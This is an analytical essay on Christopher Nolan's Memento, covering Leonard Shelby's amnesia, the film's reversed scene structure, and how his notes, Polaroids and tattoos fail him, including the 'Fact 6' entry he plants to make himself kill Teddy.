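# Leonard Shelby's notes and tattoos in Memento: how a man without new memories misleads his later self

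## The film's story in the order it happens

Christopher Nolan wrote and directed *Memento* (2000), a crime thriller about Leonard Shelby (Guy Pearce), a former insurance investigator who can no longer form lasting memories and is hunting the man he blames for his wife's death. The idea came from Nolan's brother Jonathan, who turned it into a short story, "Memento Mori", while Christopher wrote the script. Leonard relies on captioned Polaroids, handwritten notes and, for whatever matters most, tattoos. His situation is extreme, but most people also leave themselves reminders and later act on them without going back over the reasons. Philosophers have used the film to discuss memory, identity and responsibility. Nolan told Neff and Argent in *Remembering Where it All Began* that any character who leaves himself notes soon raises the question "How much do we trust ourselves?"

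### What Leonard can and cannot remember

Anterograde amnesia is an inability to form lasting new memories after an injury or illness, while many earlier memories remain. Leonard's began with a blow to the head. He knows his name, his old job and his marriage, and he says the last thing he remembers is his wife dying. New memories last about fifteen minutes, as the critic Andy Klein estimates in Salon's *Everything you wanted to know about "Memento"* (2001), and less when Leonard is stressed or distracted.

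Leonard misdescribes his condition when he tells a motel clerk that he has "no short-term memory" (transcribed in Greatest Films' *Greatest Film Scenes*), and NYU's medical-humanities page on the film repeats the mistake. Kania (2009), in *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a book of philosophers' essays on *Memento*, points out that Leonard's short-term memory works perfectly well. He can hold a conversation, drive across town, and check a driving licence against his tattoos and draw a conclusion, but he can no longer turn short-term memories into lasting ones.

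Some things do get through. Leonard says that he can learn by "conditioning", meaning repetition until an act becomes automatic, so he reaches for the photographs in his pocket without having to remember that he carries them. When he takes his shirt off he half expects the tattoos, Nolan told Neff and Argent, but has no idea how he knows about them. Feelings carry over too: Kania (2009), in *Memento*, a chapter for a companion to philosophy and film, picks out Leonard's complaint that he feels angry or guilty and can't say why. (How closely real patients resemble him is a clinical matter, and the film's press kit, according to TCM's *Memento*, disclaimed accuracy.)

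A *reset* is the point at which Leonard loses everything he has learned since the previous reset, apart from what he recorded outside his mind. The Leonard who makes a record before a reset is the record's *writer*, and the Leonard who relies on it afterwards is its *reader*. They share a body, handwriting and a past up to the night of the injury, but the reader can't ask the writer anything.

### The two sequences and their labels

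Nolan split the story into two strands and alternated between them. The black-and-white scenes, mostly under a minute long, appear in chronological order. The colour scenes last around five minutes each and appear in reverse order, though time runs forward within each one. All the black-and-white scenes take place before the colour ones.

Klein numbered the black-and-white scenes 1 to 22 and lettered the colour scenes A to V in story order. Kania added Ω for the killing under the opening credits. This killing is the last event in the story and the only scene that Nolan ran backwards, so that a Polaroid fades to blank, blood runs up a wall and a bullet returns to the gun. The two strands meet in scene 22/A, which turns from black and white to colour as another Polaroid develops. The change is so gradual that many viewers miss it.

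```
Story order    1  2  3 … 20  21  22/A  B  C  D … T  U  V  Ω
Screen order   Ω  1  V  2  U  3  T … 20  C  21  B  22/A
```

Fold the upper line at 22/A, so that the second half lies backwards beneath the first, and 1 sits above V, 2 above U, and so on down to 21 above B. Reading the pairs from the outside in gives the lower line. Nolan's word for the shape was "hairpin". (Kania prints V ahead of 1 in one version of the screen order, but the running times in his own scene table put 1 first, as here.)

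The black-and-white scenes run for about 25 minutes and cover perhaps an hour or two of Leonard's first day. The colour scenes run for about 83 minutes and continue into his third day. Kania estimates the whole span at 48 hours in one chapter and about 36 in the other, and either figure fits three days and two nights.

### From the attack to the killing of Teddy

The viewer learns about events before the first day only from Leonard's recollections and what other people say. As Leonard tells it, he woke one night to his wife Catherine's muffled cries, took his gun, and found a masked man raping her in the bathroom. He shot the man. Someone else then grabbed him from behind and threw him against a mirror, which ended the fight and left him unable to make new memories. He believes that Catherine died that night and that the second man got away. The police don't accept that there was a second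 man. Leonard has concluded that this man's first name is John or James, calls him "John G", and intends to kill him. It is unclear where Leonard got the name. People who wrote in about the Salon article asked, but Klein (2001) had no answer in *Everything you wanted to know about "Memento"*, a page of replies with the same title as the article.

The main story begins with Leonard in room 21 of the Discount Inn, on the phone with a caller he can't identify. He mostly talks about Sammy Jankis, a man whose insurance claim he once investigated and who seemed to have the condition Leonard has now. Leonard had the claim denied on the grounds that the condition was mental, not physical. Sammy's wife, who was diabetic, took this to mean that her husband was in some sense faking. To test him, she asked him for her insulin injection several times within a short period. He gave it each time, and she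 fell into a coma and died. During the call, Leonard tattoos a new fact about John G on his thigh, "access to drugs", which he changes to "drug dealer" at the caller's suggestion.

The caller is Teddy (Joe Pantoliano), a policeman or former policeman whose full name is John Edward Gammell. Leonard finds a tattoo that reads "Never answer the phone" and hangs up. Teddy keeps ringing, has an envelope pushed under the door, and finally gets him to come down to the lobby. There Teddy sends him to a derelict building to kill a man he says is John G. The man is Jimmy Grantz, a drug dealer who thinks he is coming to a deal. He has $200,000 in the boot of his Jaguar, and Teddy wants the money. Leonard strangles Jimmy, photographs the body and changes into the dead man's suit. As he drags Jimmy to the basement, he thinks he hears him whisper "Sammy", and he begins to suspect that he has killed the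 wrong man.

Teddy turns up and, when Leonard confronts him, says that Leonard killed the real John G over a year ago and forgot it. He says that Catherine survived the attack, that she was the diabetic, and that she died of insulin Leonard gave her. According to Teddy, the real Sammy was a fraud, and Leonard has attributed his own story to him. Teddy adds that there are plenty of John G's and that he is one himself.

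The film never settles whether this is true. In its favour, a split-second cut puts Leonard in Sammy's chair in a mental institution, and Leonard has a flash of himself injecting his wife's thigh. Against it, he says flatly that she had no diabetes, and he ought to know, since she would have had it before his injury. He also shouldn't be able to remember killing her afterwards, even disguised as Sammy's story. Klein, in Salon, first explains the injection as an image that Teddy's words put into Leonard's head, then notices that the same shot seems to return hours later at another character's house, when Leonard should have forgotten the conversation. Kania suggests repression. If Leonard's trouble is partly psychological, his memories from before the attack may be unreliable too, though that leaves it unclear what state he was in between the attack and her death. On the official website,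 Leonard has escaped from an institution, but Kania argues that the website is not part of the film. Nolan told Neff and Argent that he had a consistent story in mind and had deliberately avoided confirming it.

Klein limits the doubt to the back story, which comes through the flashbacks of a man with brain damage. The events of the three days happen in front of the camera, and the viewer has no reason to disbelieve them. The viewer can follow exactly how the killing of Jimmy leads to the killing of Teddy without settling the question of Catherine's death.

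Leonard decides to make Teddy his next John G and leaves records that will send his later self after Teddy. He drives Jimmy's Jaguar to a tattoo parlour and has Teddy's licence number tattooed on his thigh. By the time he leaves, his memory has reset again. In the pocket of Jimmy's suit, which he is wearing, he finds a beer coaster with a message to come by Ferdy's Bar, and he goes there.

The message on the coaster was for Jimmy. Leonard assumes it was for him because it is in his pocket and nothing on the coaster shows otherwise. He lacks its *provenance*, meaning information about who made a record, when, on what evidence and for what purpose. The "drug dealer" tattoo also lacks provenance, since nothing on his thigh shows that the detail came from a telephone caller.

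At Ferdy's, Leonard meets Natalie (Carrie-Anne Moss), who works there and was Jimmy's girlfriend. She recognises Jimmy's car, but sees Leonard get out of it. She has heard of a man who can't remember anything, so she tests Leonard by serving him a beer that has been spat in. When he drinks it, she takes him home. Dodd, another dealer, expected drugs or money from Jimmy and now thinks she has the $200,000. So she hides every pen in the house and insults Leonard and his wife until he hits her. Then she waits in her car while he hunts for something to write with. A few minutes later she comes back in and says Dodd gave her the bruises, and Leonard promises to deal with him. Her manipulation is cold, but Kania points out that she is in danger only because of what Leonard did to Jimmy, and she later helps him more than she needs to.

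Teddy, who still wants the money in the boot, is waiting in the Jaguar. He warns Leonard against Natalie and recommends the Discount Inn, where the clerk, Burt, rents him a second room. That night Leonard hires an escort to help him re-enact the night of the attack, and afterwards burns some of his wife's belongings on waste ground.

On the second day, Dodd spots the Jaguar and chases Leonard. Leonard escapes, finds Dodd's address among his notes, and waits in Dodd's motel bathroom to ambush him, armed with a bottle. Then his memory resets. He assumes the bathroom is his own and takes a shower. When Dodd walks in, Leonard takes him for an intruder, knocks him out and shuts him in the closet. Teddy then comes over and helps Leonard force Dodd to leave town.

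Leonard goes back to Natalie for an explanation. She sees his tattoos and offers to trace the licence plate number. On the third day she hands him a copy of the registration, in the name of John Edward Gammell, and directions to a quiet place outside town, the building where Jimmy died. Leonard checks the name against his tattoos, concludes that Teddy is John G and calls to ask him over, then writes "Kill him" on Teddy's photograph. Teddy comes at once. At the building, he protests that Leonard doesn't know who he is and begs him to look in the basement, but Leonard shoots him.

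### What the backward order does to the viewer

Nolan wanted to tell the story from the point of view of a man who, when he meets someone, doesn't know whether they have met before or whether to trust them. He put the colour scenes in reverse order so that the audience would lack the same information Leonard does. Each colour scene opens partway through the action. The viewer learns what led up to it only in the next colour scene, which ends on a moment the viewer has already seen. Nolan calls this repetition a "loop".

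The reversed order of the colour scenes affects Leonard's records most, because the viewer sees them before learning how he came to make them. Within the first six minutes Leonard looks at a photograph of Teddy with the caption "Don't believe his lies", and the viewer knows as little as he does about who wrote it or why. He writes the caption in a scene that begins an hour and forty minutes into the film. In between, he consults the photograph and acts on it, and the viewer knows only that the caption is in his handwriting. The quarrel with Natalie is also shown in reverse, with a shorter delay. The film first shows Leonard searching for a pen and Natalie, bruised, asking for help. Only the next colour scene reveals what he was so desperate to write down.

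The viewer's position doesn't match Leonard's perfectly, because the viewer knows what will happen later, can remember it, and by the end can put the three days together, which Leonard never can. A limited-edition DVD includes a version with the scenes in story order, and Kania found it almost as hard to follow as the original. But the viewer must experience the notes differently in that version, learning the reason for them before watching Leonard go wrong, whereas in the released film the viewer has been relying on the same captions as Leonard.

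Nolan thought that this affected how people judged the ending. By the time Teddy makes his speech, they have spent the whole film seeing a photograph on which Leonard has written that Teddy lies, and they have to weigh that note against the speech. Nolan told Neff and Argent that people disagreed about whether Teddy was lying because they gave different weight to the two, though this was his impression of audiences and not a survey finding.

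## How Leonard's record system works and how it fails

The photograph of Teddy is one of many *self-authored records*, the photographs, notes and tattoos that Leonard makes for his own later use. He can't remember making them, so the system has to work without that memory, and it often does. On the third day he arranges to meet Natalie at a restaurant, forgets, has lunch with Teddy, returns to the motel, finds a note from her and gets to the restaurant after all. But the system also fails at times when Leonard isn't lying to himself. A completely honest writer would have the same problems, so these failures should be distinguished from the deliberate one that sends him after Teddy.

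### What he records and where

Leonard takes Polaroids of people and things he will need to recognise. One of his tattoos lists them as "house, car, friend, foe", according to Shmoop's study guide *Tattoos*. *Memento: In Search of Remembrance* describes how he writes a name under each picture and a short explanation on the back. The picture of Teddy shows what he looked like when Leonard took it, but the explanation is Leonard's opinion of him, and nothing on the photograph helps Leonard's later self judge how good that opinion was. The pictures also offer little beyond a likeness. Pelan reports in *Lived All Our Best Times Left With the Worst* that the film-makers wanted the Polaroids "a bit crappy" and short of detail.

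Leonard uses paper for things that won't matter for long, such as an appointment or a reminder to shave, and for drafting the wording of tattoos. In his motel room he keeps a wall-mounted chart of clues, which the reference site Filmsite places in room 304. When he changes rooms, he packs up his things and sets them out again. The chart lets him see several clues side by side, which he can't easily do with a pocketful of photographs. He also carries a file, which Pelan calls bulky and incomplete, on his wife's killing. It is the only large record in his collection that other people started.

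Leonard tattoos information that he considers vital. He says so in a line quoted in Shmoop's *Memento Identity Quotes*, and the philosopher Andy Clark describes the tattoos the same way in *Memento's Revenge*. *Memento's lessons*, a psychology handout from Villanova University, adds a second criterion, that Leonard expects the information to stay the same. Some tattoos are standing orders ("eat", "buy film"), some are warnings, and most of the rest concern John G, including a numbered list of facts.

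The position of each tattoo depends on how Leonard will come to read it. "Eat" is upside-down on his belly, so he can read it when he looks down. Nolan told Neff and Argent that he wanted "Remember Sammy Jankis" on Leonard's hand because Leonard would constantly see it there. The later facts about John G are on his thigh, where they are much easier to miss, and Shmoop wonders what happens on days when Leonard forgets to look there.

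### How he finds the records after a reset

In scene 1, Leonard describes what it is like to wake up in a motel room with his condition. Out of habit, he then checks the bedside drawer and his pockets. He finds other records by chance. In scene E he has settled down to watch television when he notices the tattoo on his hand, and at the end of scene S he sees it again in a restaurant bathroom. If he undresses, he finds the list on his body, which starts with the words "the facts" on his wrist.

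Nolan had read about habit memory while researching the film. He told Neff and Argent that someone with Leonard's condition could learn to play the piano, forget every lesson, and discover the skill only when he sat down at the keyboard. Leonard's search for his own notes works the same way. He calls it acting by instinct, though the Villanova handout objects to the word because he had to learn all of it.

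He also needs to know that he has a condition, or he would have no reason to look for his notes. One purpose of the Sammy Jankis story is to give him this knowledge. Nolan said that he made Leonard the investigator of a similar case so that Leonard would have researched the condition before he had it. Leonard still remembers what he learned because his older memories survived the injury, and the tattoo on his hand reminds him of it several times a day.

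However, repetition works just as well on a false story as on a true one. Teddy claims that Leonard has conditioned himself to believe his version of Sammy's life by repeating it. Teddy may be lying, but if he is right, the habit that gets Leonard to his records each morning has also entrenched a false belief. Leonard couldn't detect it by introspection, because a well-practised story comes to mind easily whether or not it is true.

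### His rules, and the warnings on his skin

Leonard sets out his main rule over lunch with Teddy in scene R. He argues that memory is unreliable, since eyewitnesses get things wrong and people misremember the shape of a room or the colour of a car. The police catch killers by collecting facts, making notes and drawing conclusions, he says, so a man who has the facts can do without memories. Nolan wanted Leonard himself to make this speech, to be fair to an audience that was relying on Leonard's memories. In *Extended Memory, the Extended Mind, and the Nature of Technology-Mediated Memory Enhancement*, Smart takes the speech as a claim that external records are better than biological memory. Kania also reads Leonard as implying that his system is superior, at least for certain purposes.

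Leonard is right that people rebuild their memories and often distort them in the process, as the Villanova handout also explains. But the comparison with police work makes his system seem more reliable than it is. A detective's notes normally carry a name and a date, and other people can question the detective, while Leonard can't remember writing his. In his speech, the police draw conclusions after making their notes, but many of his own notes are already conclusions.

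Leonard evidently trusts a note in his own handwriting more than anything the person in front of him says, though none of his tattoos states this rule. In scene B, Teddy turns up at the tattoo parlour and urges him to leave town, but Leonard sees his own note about Teddy's lies and escapes through a back window. It would make sense for him to distrust other people's writing too, but in the same scene he obeys a message someone else wrote on the beer coaster in Jimmy's suit.

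The tattoos do include several warnings:

- "Consider the source", with "Memory is treachery" under it
- "Don't trust"
- "Hide your weakness"
- "Notes can be lost"
- "Camera doesn't lie"
- "Never answer the phone"

"Consider the source" is excellent advice, but Leonard can rarely follow it because he doesn't write down his sources. "Don't trust" doesn't name anyone, and taken literally it would rule out his own notes too. He ignores "Hide your weakness" almost constantly, explaining his condition to the motel clerk, Natalie and an unidentified caller, which shows each of them how to take advantage of it.

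"Camera doesn't lie" is true only in a narrow sense, because a genuine photograph can still leave out what Leonard needs to know. When he stops taking calls, an envelope arrives under his door with a Polaroid of him covered in blood, smiling and pointing to an empty patch on his chest. Nothing in the film suggests that the picture is fake, but nothing with it explains who took it, when, or why he was so happy. It gets him back on the phone, as the sender wanted.

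On that call, in scene 20, Leonard asks why the caller keeps ringing and says nobody should believe a person with his condition. He doesn't apply this to his records, though he has had the condition while writing every note and caption since the attack.

### Failures that need no lie from Leonard

A record helps Leonard only if he gathers sound evidence, writes it down, keeps the record, finds it when he needs it, and interprets it correctly. Each step can fail on its own, and the film has examples of all five failures.

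Leonard's evidence-gathering fails in scenes 11 to 14, when Fact 5 changes from "access to drugs" to "drug dealer". In Kania's scene tables, Leonard is preparing to tattoo the first wording when the phone rings. The caller says something that links John G to drugs. Leonard works on the tattoo and checks the police file, and then the caller suggests the second wording.

The new wording narrows the suspects from people with access to drugs to people who deal them, which excludes any pharmacist, nurse, addict or policeman who has access but doesn't deal. It therefore needs better evidence than the old wording, but Leonard has only the word of a caller whose name he doesn't know. The caller is Teddy, who needs the description to fit Jimmy Grantz. Nolan described the drug connection to Neff and Argent as a kind of red herring, in which Teddy creates a suspicious appearance and Leonard sees links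 to his own story that probably aren't there. The later stages of the record system all work. The tattoo accurately copies Leonard's conclusion, he can't lose it, and he understands it when he reads it.

Leonard already had a warning on his arm that might have prevented this. In scene 15, after Fact 5 has been changed, he starts to scratch at a bandage. In scene 16 he uncovers the tattoo beneath it, "Never answer the phone", and asks who is calling. He had recorded the warning in the most durable way he could, but found it too late to protect Fact 5.

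In scene F, Leonard can't write a note because Natalie has hidden the pens. She tells him to his face that she is going to use him, and taunts him that he won't remember, in a line that Movie Mistakes quotes. He understands her perfectly and searches the room for a pen, but when she comes back in, the thought has gone. This fits an informal comment that a cognitive psychologist made on an internet discussion board, which Pelan repeats. The psychologist said that Leonard could hold on to a thought indefinitely as long as he concentrated on it, but that the slam of a car door might be enough to make him lose it.

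An unwritten note is harder for Leonard to deal with than a lost one, because no gap in his records shows him that anything is missing. He starts again with what is in front of him, which is Natalie with a bruised face, saying that Dodd hit her. Her bruises and the danger from Dodd are real, but Dodd didn't cause the bruises. The one remaining clue is Leonard's hand, which he flexes as though it hurts, as Shmoop's *Memento Manipulation Quotes* points out. His sore knuckles are evidence that he has hit somebody, recorded without a pen and impossible for Natalie to hide, but he doesn't know what he hit and doesn't connect them with her face.

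Teddy does the opposite in scene H. He explains that Natalie helps Jimmy deal drugs, then offers Leonard a pen and tells him to write "Do not trust her", as Soda and Telepaths' *Without Memories* quotes the line. The Villanova handout uses this exchange to show that if Leonard wrote the warning down, he would later have no idea that it came from somebody untrustworthy. The failure would again be in the writing, this time because the note would omit the speaker's name. Since the note would be in Leonard's own hand, he would read it as his own judgement.

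Teddy's warning about Natalie is largely correct, since she has just tricked Leonard. Teddy's reasons for giving it include the money in the Jaguar. Leonard's existing note on Teddy applies to everything Teddy says, so if Leonard follows it, he will reject good advice. If he writes the advice down without naming Teddy as the source, he may accept it for no good reason. A note such as "Teddy says not to trust Natalie, and he seems to want my car" would have let him consider Teddy's motives and the evidence against Natalie separately.

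Later that day, in scene I, Leonard sets up his things in room 304 of the Discount Inn, which he takes to be his only room. He already has room 21 there, and he doesn't find out until the third day that he has two. In Nolan's first draft, Leonard stayed at three different hotels. Nolan replaced them with one motel where Leonard is conned into renting two rooms. This is a failure of retrieval, because the clerk knows Leonard has a room but Leonard doesn't have that information when he gets to the desk. The clerk gains by not mentioning it, and can exploit the gap without tampering with Leonard's notes, simply by treating him as a new guest when he asks for a room.

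Keeping is the stage Leonard worries about most, to judge by "Notes can be lost", and he does lose things. At the restaurant in scene S, Natalie hands him his key to room 304 and his Polaroid of the Discount Inn, which had somehow ended up with her. He gets them back only because she chooses to return them, and she had hidden the pens two days earlier.

In these episodes, Natalie controls whether Leonard can write, and Teddy tries to control what he writes about. Leonard can't detect either method by checking the handwriting on his notes, because he writes them all himself.

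### What the records leave out

Leonard's notes and captions mostly give conclusions without reasons, and they have no dates. Teddy tells him that he is playing detective without knowing how long ago the attack was. Leonard can't work it out from the tattoos, since he could have got them over a month or over several years. Nolan saw a sign of elapsed time in Leonard's reaction to them. Leonard isn't completely surprised, which implies that the film shows a late stage of the story, after earlier rounds. But this faint sense of familiarity doesn't help him put two facts in order or notice that one of them is out of date.

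The missing sources are a more serious problem. Psychologists use the term *source memory* for remembering where a piece of information came from, and the Villanova handout calls it particularly vulnerable in everyone. People often remember a fact but forget who told them, or whether they saw the thing or imagined it. Leonard believes his system is better than memory, and here it easily could be, because a few extra words would record the source. He leaves those words out, so his notes have the same weakness as ordinary memory.

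Sometimes Leonard loses even the meaning of a record. One tattoo reads "I'm no different", and Shmoop's guide leaves open whether it means that he is no different from other people or from the man he was before the injury. Whoever wrote it presumably knew, but Leonard now has only the words and has to guess, as any viewer does.

Leonard's records also don't show which facts he is sure of and which he only suspects. "Fact 1: male" and "Fact 5: drug dealer" have the same kind of label, though the attacker's sex must have been far easier to establish than his occupation. Facts 3 and 4 are partial exceptions. Fact 4 gives John G's surname as a G followed by a blank, which shows that Leonard didn't know the rest. Fact 3 reads "first name John", with "or James" added in Leonard's own hand. The addition shows that he changed his mind about the name or became less certain of it, but not why. It also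 makes the description fit more men, including Jimmy Grantz.

Leonard's records leave out reasons partly for lack of space. The back of a Polaroid has little room for them, and a home-made tattoo has even less. Leonard begins shaving his thigh for a tattoo in scene 3, starts preparing his tools in scene 9, and is still settling the wording in scene 14. He won't lengthen the tattoo to say that the information came from a man on the phone. He could put the reasons on paper or on the wall chart and tattoo only the result, but he doesn't, so the information he treats as most important has the least to support it.

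The tattoos encourage *endorsement*, which means accepting what a record says as true without checking it. Leonard reserves his skin for facts that matter and won't change, so finding a fact there gives him a reason to think he was once sure of it. Fact 5 shows how weak that reason can be. He revised it on a stranger's suggestion before he had finished tattooing it, so it had already failed his own test of stability by the time he inked it. Permanence protects a tattoo from wind, fire and Natalie's interference, but it also makes an original mistake harder to remove. The finished tattoo keeps no trace of "access to drugs", the more cautious wording Leonard had meant to use before the phone rang.

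## How Leonard misleads his later self, step by step

Leonard had little evidence for "drug dealer", but he believed it when he tattooed it. He doesn't have that excuse for the next fact on his thigh, a licence-plate number. In scene A, minutes after strangling Jimmy, he writes the number down as if it were John G's. He knows that it is Teddy's, and he has no reason to think that Teddy attacked his wife. Two days later he kills Teddy because of it. This is *self-manipulation*, in which a person arranges what their later self will see so that it does what they want now, without its informed agreement.

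### What he does in scene A

When Teddy arrives at the derelict building, Leonard already suspects that he has killed the wrong man. He pretends not to know Teddy, and Teddy plays along until Leonard demands to know who Jimmy was. Teddy then tells him that the hunt ended over a year ago. He says he took the photograph of Leonard smiling and covered in blood straight after the killing that ended it. In Klein's account, Teddy meant the picture as evidence for Leonard that he had taken his revenge. Since then Teddy has found other men for Leonard to kill. He claims that he was giving Leonard something to live for, though he admits that he was also interested in the money in the boot of Jimmy's car. He adds that Leonard removed the missing pages from the police file himself, to create a puzzle he could never solve.

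Leonard could write some of this down. Instead he throws Teddy's car keys into long grass, which Kania takes as a way to gain time. He needs the time because he has perhaps fifteen minutes before he forgets the conversation, and Teddy mustn't see what Leonard does next.

In voice-over, Leonard asks whether he can't just let himself forget what Teddy has told him. He reasons that Teddy is a John G, so Teddy can be *his* John G. He then asks whether he would lie to himself to be happy, and decides that in Teddy's case he would. Pelan describes the note of Teddy's registration as falsifying evidence, which seems right. Pelan also places Leonard's reluctance to move on "somewhere in his subconscious". That may be true of his deeper motives, but the plan itself is fully conscious, and he puts it into words before he carries it out.

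Leonard turns over the Polaroid of Teddy and writes "Don't believe his lies". He took the picture earlier the same day, in the motel car park in scene 22, and wrote "Teddy" on it because Teddy said he was undercover and told him to write that name.

Next Leonard burns two photographs, one of himself after the earlier killing and one he has just taken of Jimmy's body. He copies Teddy's number plate onto a note for a tattoo: "Fact 6: car license SG13 7IU". Then he photographs Jimmy's Jaguar, throws his gun into its boot on top of the $200,000, and takes the car. When Teddy tries to stop him, Leonard says, "I'd rather be mistaken for a dead guy than a murderer." Klein points out that driving around with Jimmy's things makes Leonard a more likely suspect than leaving them behind would have.

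Leonard also empties the gun. Klein thinks he does this so he will later believe he hasn't used it, but Leonard strangled Jimmy, so there was no shot to hide. It's hard to be sure that every act in the scene was part of the plan.

On the way to the tattoo parlour, Leonard closes his eyes at the wheel and wonders whether the world is still there. He tells himself he has to believe in a world outside his own mind, and that what he does still has meaning even if he can't remember it. He uses much the same argument on the third day, in scene S, when Natalie asks what good revenge will do him if he forgets it. He replies that his wife deserves it whether or not he knows about it.

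This belief is reasonable for a man in his condition, but it counts against what he has just done. If the meaning of an act depends on the world outside Leonard's head, killing Teddy can avenge Catherine only if Teddy attacked her, and Leonard has no evidence that he did.

During the drive, brief shots also show Catherine touching a tattoo on Leonard's chest that reads "I've done it". Klein argues that this can't be a memory. Leonard doesn't have that tattoo, and the same shot shows his tattoo about John G raping and killing his wife, even though she is lying beside him. It must be a fantasy of how he'll feel when the hunt is over.

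The monologue also at least partly explains one of the obscure tattoos, "I'm no different." Leonard thinks that everyone needs mirrors to remind them who they are, and that he is no different. He has probably had this thought before, since the words are already on his skin.

The film's last line is "Now … where was I?", which Culture Snob's *The Form Is the Function* calls a sick joke by Nolan. Leonard thinks it as he pulls up at the tattoo parlour, and it may mean that his memory has already reset. If so, he has forgotten the lie by the time he orders the tattoo, and he orders it in good faith because he is holding a note in his own handwriting.

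### True words in misleading places

| Record | Is it literally true? | What the reader will infer | What Leonard leaves out or destroys |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Don't believe his lies", on Teddy's Polaroid | Yes, in that Teddy does lie to him | Teddy can't be trusted about anything, and I found this out by investigating him | Which of Teddy's statements were lies, and what Teddy had just told him |
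| "Fact 6: car license SG13 7IU", first a note, then a tattoo | The number is correct for Teddy's car, but it isn't a fact about John G | My investigation traced the attacker's car | That he copied it from the car in front of him after choosing its owner as his next target |
| Polaroid of the Jaguar | The picture is genuine, but the car is stolen | This is my car | That the car was Jimmy's, and that he came in a pickup |
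| Polaroid of himself covered in blood (burned) | Genuine, though he has only Teddy's word for what it shows | Nothing, because he'll never see it | The best sign that he has already had his revenge |
| Polaroid of Jimmy's body (burned) | Genuine | Nothing, for the same reason | The evidence that he killed a man that day |

Leonard writes very little that is false. "Don't believe his lies" would be sound advice about anybody, but it does harm here because it doesn't say which of Teddy's statements are lies, and Leonard can't tell when he reads it later. The licence-plate number is accurate, and on a scrap of paper marked "Teddy's car" it would be harmless. The false part is the label "Fact 6", which puts the number on a list of things Leonard has discovered about his wife's attacker.

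A reader who suspected the tattoo and checked it would therefore find nothing wrong. The car exists, the number is right, and its owner is called John G. To catch the lie, he would have to ask how the number got on the list, and the list doesn't include that for most of Leonard's facts, including this one.

Leonard burns two photographs because either could end his search. He might have learned from the older one, with Teddy's explanation written on the back, that his hunt was over. The newer one, of Jimmy's body, might have led him to the same conclusion wrongly. Kania supposes that Leonard took it as a memento of his vengeance. He could easily have later mistaken the dead man for John G and stopped looking, in which case Teddy would have lived.

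Leonard doesn't need to modify his memory of this conversation, because he'll lose it anyway. He only has to make sure that he keeps no written record of it. DC Film Society's *Modern Classics* reads the scene as showing that people modify their memories to fit their preconceptions, which may be true of people in general.

Leonard didn't need a false charge to get Teddy killed. Kania notes that he could have shot Teddy on the spot, or left himself a note to kill Teddy for what Teddy had really done, which might even have been more secure. But in an honest note, Leonard would have had to mention that Teddy tricked him into killing a man, and perhaps that the original attacker was already dead. He would then have had an enemy but no John G. to hunt. The false version lets him forget Jimmy's death and gives him back his purpose.

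### From the tattoo parlour to the shooting

Leonard first uses the caption almost at once, in scene B. Teddy urges him to leave town, claiming to be a snitch and saying that a bad cop has been phoning Leonard. Teddy is himself the policeman who has been making the calls. Leonard looks at the photograph and rightly decides not to believe him, though Teddy's lies here have nothing to do with Catherine.

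In scene H, Leonard's distrust of Teddy harms him. Teddy warns him against Natalie, with good reason, but by the following night Leonard is in her bed. She discovers his tattoos there, and the next morning she offers to trace the license plate. If Leonard had taken Teddy's advice, he might never have received the name that led him to Teddy.

Some of what follows depends on luck. Because of his photograph of the Jaguar, Leonard keeps driving a car that Natalie recognises and that brings Dodd after him, and Dodd could have ended the plan on the second day. But Teddy wants the money in the car's boot, so he stays close by and comes straight over when Leonard finally calls him. Leonard seems to have taken the Jaguar partly on impulse, and he probably didn't plan for any of this.

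In scene S, Natalie gives Leonard the results of her search, which are copies of a genuine driving licence and registration. A viewer wrote to Klein that the plate seemed to change during the film. Klein replied that the plate and registration both read SG13 7IU, and that Leonard writes his 1 and his I identically. Klein had also heard that the vehicle department's computer tries look-alike characters when it can't find an exact match. Natalie may not be neutral, since she has lost Jimmy and suggests the building where he died, and Klein finds a few hints that she is steering Leonard too. But she doesn't need to alter any documents, because the real ones incriminate Teddy as soon as Leonard believes Fact 6.

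Back at the Discount Inn in scene T, Leonard compares the papers with his tattoos. His reasoning comes to this:

1. John G's car has the plate SG13 7IU. (Leonard planted this in scene A, and he had no evidence for it.)
2. The car with that plate belongs to John Edward Gammell. (True, and the registration proves it.)
3. John Edward Gammell is the man I call Teddy. (True, and the picture on the driving licence proves it.)
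4. Therefore Teddy is John G.

Leonard's logic is sound. He has checked his notes against an outside source, as a good investigator should, and the result looks like strong confirmation. Few cars belong to a man called John or James with a surname starting with G, so a mistaken plate number on his thigh would be very unlikely to lead to one of them. Leonard is therefore justified in being more confident in Fact 6 than he was before the search.

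The name and the plate match because Leonard chose the plate for its owner's name. Teddy had just told him that he was a John G, and Leonard picked him partly for that reason. Leonard therefore derived the second clue from the first, though they look like independent clues that agree. Teddy's alias adds to the suspicion. Leonard wrote "Teddy" on the photograph at Teddy's request, so a man called John G now seems to have been hiding his name from him.

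Leonard now writes "He is the one" and "Kill him" on the photograph. He has worked out this conclusion carefully and sincerely believes it, but by recording it he passes on the original lie in a stronger form. TCM gives the finished inscription as "Teddy--Don't believe his lies--He is the one--Kill him." Leonard wrote the name at Teddy's request, the warning to mislead himself, and the rest in good faith. The lines are undated and in the same handwriting, so they look like a single judgement.

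In scene U, Leonard goes down to the lobby, explains his condition to Burt and pays for his room before Teddy arrives. In scene V, they drive out to the derelict building. Teddy asks why they are going there, and Leonard says he doesn't know. He may be hiding his purpose, but he may have forgotten it, because once inside he takes out the photograph and reads it again. If he has forgotten, he has lost the reasoning he went through in scene T and is following its conclusion as an order.

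A pickup is parked outside with bullets on the seat. Leonard drove a pickup to this building two days earlier and left without it, and the bullets are presumably from the gun he unloaded. He looks inside the truck but doesn't recognise it as his, and the photograph in his pocket identifies the Jaguar as his car. Teddy tries to draw him away from the truck.

Leonard then seizes Teddy, holds the gun to his face and orders him to beg Leonard's wife for forgiveness. Teddy pleads with him to look in the basement, where Jimmy's body might have made Leonard doubt what he was doing. But Leonard has a note not to believe Teddy, so he shoots him and, in scene Ω, takes a Polaroid of the body. Burning a similar picture of Jimmy had helped lead him to this killing.

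### What the deception depends on

Four conditions make it work:

1. The writer expects to forget. Someone who sets a bedroom clock ten minutes fast usually remembers doing so and subtracts the ten minutes. Leonard can count on having forgotten the trick by the time he sees its results.
2. The reader trusts the hand. If Leonard treated his own notes as he treats a stranger's claims, the caption and the tattoo would only be things to look into.
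3. The contrary records are gone. Leonard burns the photographs, and he never writes down Teddy's account.
4. The reader can't trace the record to its motive. "Fact 6" gives no hint that he wrote it in anger, or that he had chosen Teddy before he had any evidence against him.

The last of these depends heavily on Leonard's habit of rarely recording where his information comes from, which makes a fact without a source look normal to him. If he always noted the date and source, Fact 6 would stand out as the one entry without them, or he would have had to invent a source, which would have been an outright lie that he could later check.

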